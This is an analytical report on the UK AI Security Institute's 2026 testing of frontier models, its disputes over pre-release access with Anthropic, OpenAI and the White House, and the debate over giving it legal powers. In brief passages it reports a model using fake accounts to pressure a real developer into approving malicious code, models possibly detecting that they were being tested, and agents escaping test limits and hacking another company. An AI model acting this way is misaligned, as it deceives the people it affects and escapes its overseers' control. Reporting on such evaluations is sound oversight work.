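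In May a newer version of Mythos completed that attack in six of ten attempts, and a second simulation that no model had solved before in three of ten. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, also reports AISI's new estimate of the pace of progress. The length of the cyber tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, whereas AISI had estimated eight months the previous November. A doubling time of *d* months means growth by a factor of

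2^(12 ÷ *d*)

in a year. The older estimate implies that task length grows about 2.8 times a year, and the newer one about 5.9 times. The newer figure is uncertain, because the latest models succeeded at so many of the short tasks that AISI could not measure their limits precisely.

Findings like these may not trouble a developer much. Anthropic had described Mythos as too powerful for general release, so AISI's results supported the company's account of its own product.

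In a later and more damaging finding, Mythos 5 used fake accounts during an AISI evaluation to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have detected that they were being tested. The episode was also awkward for AISI because its test had affected a member of the public.

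In their safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, developers credit AISI with finding flaws. This is the best evidence of AISI's practical results, because it shows that companies received specific findings and took them seriously. However, companies also benefit from showing that an outsider has tested their models.

### Warning the prime minister

AISI's directors sent Burnham a much broader warning in November 2026. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, wrote that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that AI systems able to improve themselves without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the next day Burnham read a committee of MPs their main conclusion, that AI capabilities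 could advance faster than people's ability to control them, although the directors remained "highly uncertain".

Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office in July. The letter was probably not the only reason for the change, because a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had forced services offline the week before.

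### Who decides what AISI publishes

The terms of AISI's testing agreements do not seem to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has the right to check a draft for trade secrets or dangerous details, or even to veto it. AISI's findings on Mythos 5 suggest that Anthropic either cannot block embarrassing results or chose not to.

Ministers probably have more control over AISI's advice to the government. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* states that Burnham asked AISI to publish the November letter. He wanted to use it in public, so the decision to publish was easy. No law would have required AISI to publish a similar letter criticising the government's own plans for AI in public services.

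### How AISI lost access in September 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave it only to approved organisations in the United States. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes the launch as the first time the company had left AISI out of pre-release testing. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked for this, but had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a summary of the Financial Times's original report. By August the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to new models.

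AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, played down the problem in a letter to Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that Anthropic had not given the model to any organisation outside the US, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The dispute widened soon after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head, Sean Cairncross, had reportedly helped to stop the US centre publishing in June. Business Standard reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg, but ministers never publicly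 confirmed a wider loss of access.

Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* gives the official US reason, which was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI's earlier work on GPT-6 Astra casts some doubt on this claim, unless US testers had already finished with the model when AISI received it.

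### How AISI regained access

On 12 October Narayan announced in a speech in London that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. NDTV Profit reported this as a reversal of the US policy. According to The Indian Express, the only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported White House request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so the speech did not establish which of the withheld models AISI had received.

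British accounts credit the restored access to personal diplomacy. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* repeats The Telegraph's report that the White House changed course after Narayan lobbied it. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that Narayan mentioned talks with the US government and developers at the United Nations in New York and at a gathering of AI companies that King Charles hosted in Scotland.

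These accounts come largely from people who had reason to claim success, and they include no explanation from the White House. US testers may simply have finished their own review. Anthropic had said in early September that it was working with the US government to offer Mythos 5.1 to more partners in the US and abroad as soon as possible.

Still, lobbying and talks with companies are the only British actions that could have made a difference, since Britain had no law to enforce. AISI's most useful supporter was its own government, whose support can help against a foreign government or a reluctant company but offers no protection if British ministers want to interfere. Narayan was also cautious about how long the arrangement would last, saying that countries that rely on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

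### What a British law could have done

The Ada Lovelace Institute has suggested that Britain could make access for testers a condition of doing business in its market of nearly 70 million people. How well this would work depends on why a developer is withholding a model. No such law exists, so the table is an inference from the events of 2026.

| Reason for withholding the model | Likely effect of a British duty to provide access |
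|---|---|
| The developer does not want AISI to test it | Strong, if the company values its British sales |
| The developer offers the model only in the US, as with Mythos 5.1 | Weak, unless Britain threatens the company's other sales |
| The US government asks the developer to wait, as in September | Moderate, because the developer could cite the duty when refusing |
| US law forbids sharing it, as in June | Weak, because the developer would have to break one country's law or leave the British market |

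RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that the US export controls of June barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's models even inside the United States. A British statute could not have made it legal under American law to give AISI the models.

Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. This would at least involve the US government, which can block access, although a later administration might not honour the guarantees.

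A British statute would be more useful against interference by British ministers, which was not the problem in September.

### Dependence on the companies

The British government wants more from AI developers than access to their models for testing. When it renamed AISI in February 2025, it also announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Anthropic promised in the announcement (UK government, 2025) to keep working closely with AISI. The government signed a memorandum with OpenAI that July. A minister who hopes a company will invest or improve public services has a reason to dislike a report that embarrasses that company.

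People also move between government and AI companies. AISI's early recruits included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying job at Anthropic in 2026 and at first intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in her letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford later resigned from ARIA, and Byrne asked whether the government would review its rules on such moves.

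Lord Booth-Smith, who had been Rishi Sunak's chief of staff when Sunak's government created AISI, represented Anthropic at a parliamentary hearing that October. His case and Clifford's show that developers can hire people who know the ministers and officials AISI relies on, though neither shows that anyone influenced a test.

The most direct danger is that a company will respond to a harsh finding by denying AISI access to its next model. In 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI shortly after AISI published a blog post about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. The timing looks suspicious, but US policy is a better explanation than retaliation, because Anthropic withheld the model from every organisation outside the US and the White House made the same request to OpenAI.

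There is no public evidence that AISI has softened a finding to please a developer or a minister, but this is weak reassurance because its draft reports and private messages to companies remain secret. Staff might also avoid a sensitive test without anyone asking them to. A good check would be for a parliamentary committee to compare, in confidence, what AISI told developers with what it published.

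### The argument over compulsory access

The Ada Lovelace Institute compares AI testing with the regulation of medicines. A drug company must supply the evidence a regulator asks for, and cannot sell the drug until the regulator approves it. AISI cannot compel developers to supply evidence or stop them from releasing a model. A developer might also change a model after the tests in ways that override its safety features. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute therefore wanted AISI and other regulators to have legal powers to demand models, training data and documents, and to block unsafe products.

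By July 2026 one research group was calling for a dedicated regulator. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the group's view that AISI had built world-class technical expertise but had too little connection to any body that could act on the results.

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to act voluntarily on dangerous models, but each developer would decide whether the evidence of danger was convincing. At the October hearing, Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw a model if AISI or the intelligence agencies gave it such evidence, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. OpenAI's representative said it could pause a model's training or release. Both warned that they could not always switch off a model that another company was running.

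The case for voluntary cooperation rests mainly on trust. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that becoming a regulator would threaten AISI's reputation as an independent technical body. Engineers may discuss a model's weaknesses more openly with an adviser than with an official who can fine their employer. A company under a legal duty might supply only what the law requires, whereas AISI benefits from informal help in understanding new systems.

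But the Tony Blair Institute also supports a narrow law on the safety of the most advanced models. It wants the law to leave technical details, such as what access testers need, to expert bodies that can update them. The disagreement is therefore more about who should hold the powers than about whether Britain should legislate.

Giving these powers to a separate regulator would solve only part of the problem. Developers would soon treat AISI's testers as regulators if AISI passed on every finding, but the regulator would have to repeat the tests if AISI passed on nothing. As a compromise, AISI could report only serious dangers, under published criteria, and the regulator could demand access only when a developer refused to cooperate. AISI's record suggests that such refusals would be uncommon, but the failures of 2024 show why the power could be useful.

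The government has avoided deciding whether to give AISI statutory powers. In March 2025 it was still promising legislation and a public consultation (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government would grant AISI those powers, the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Narayan said in his October 2026 speech that the government would legislate wherever necessary. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

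### Parliament, the press and the public

MPs anticipated the access problem. In July 2026 the Commons science committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. In September Onwurah wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had escaped their test limits and hacked another company.

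Parliament has also had trouble getting a prompt response from AISI itself. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that AISI took almost two months to answer the committee's request for a meeting, then proposed a date when MPs would be away. AISI has good reason to reply because it needs Parliament's support, but no statute requires it to report to Parliament. Byrne's scrutiny did produce de Zoete's letter to him, which is one of the few official statements on the loss of Mythos 5.1.

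Most of what the public knows about the dispute came from journalists. The Financial Times revealed that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1, Politico reported the White House request, and The Telegraph was first to report its reversal. This coverage made the problem harder for ministers to ignore, though they may already have been working on it privately. Journalists have also examined AISI critically. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether it was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

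The wider public has shown little interest in AISI's legal position. In May 2025 someone started a parliamentary petition to make AISI a statutory body. Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (2025) recorded 15 signatures while the petition was open and projected a final total of 84, far below the 10,000 needed for a government response.
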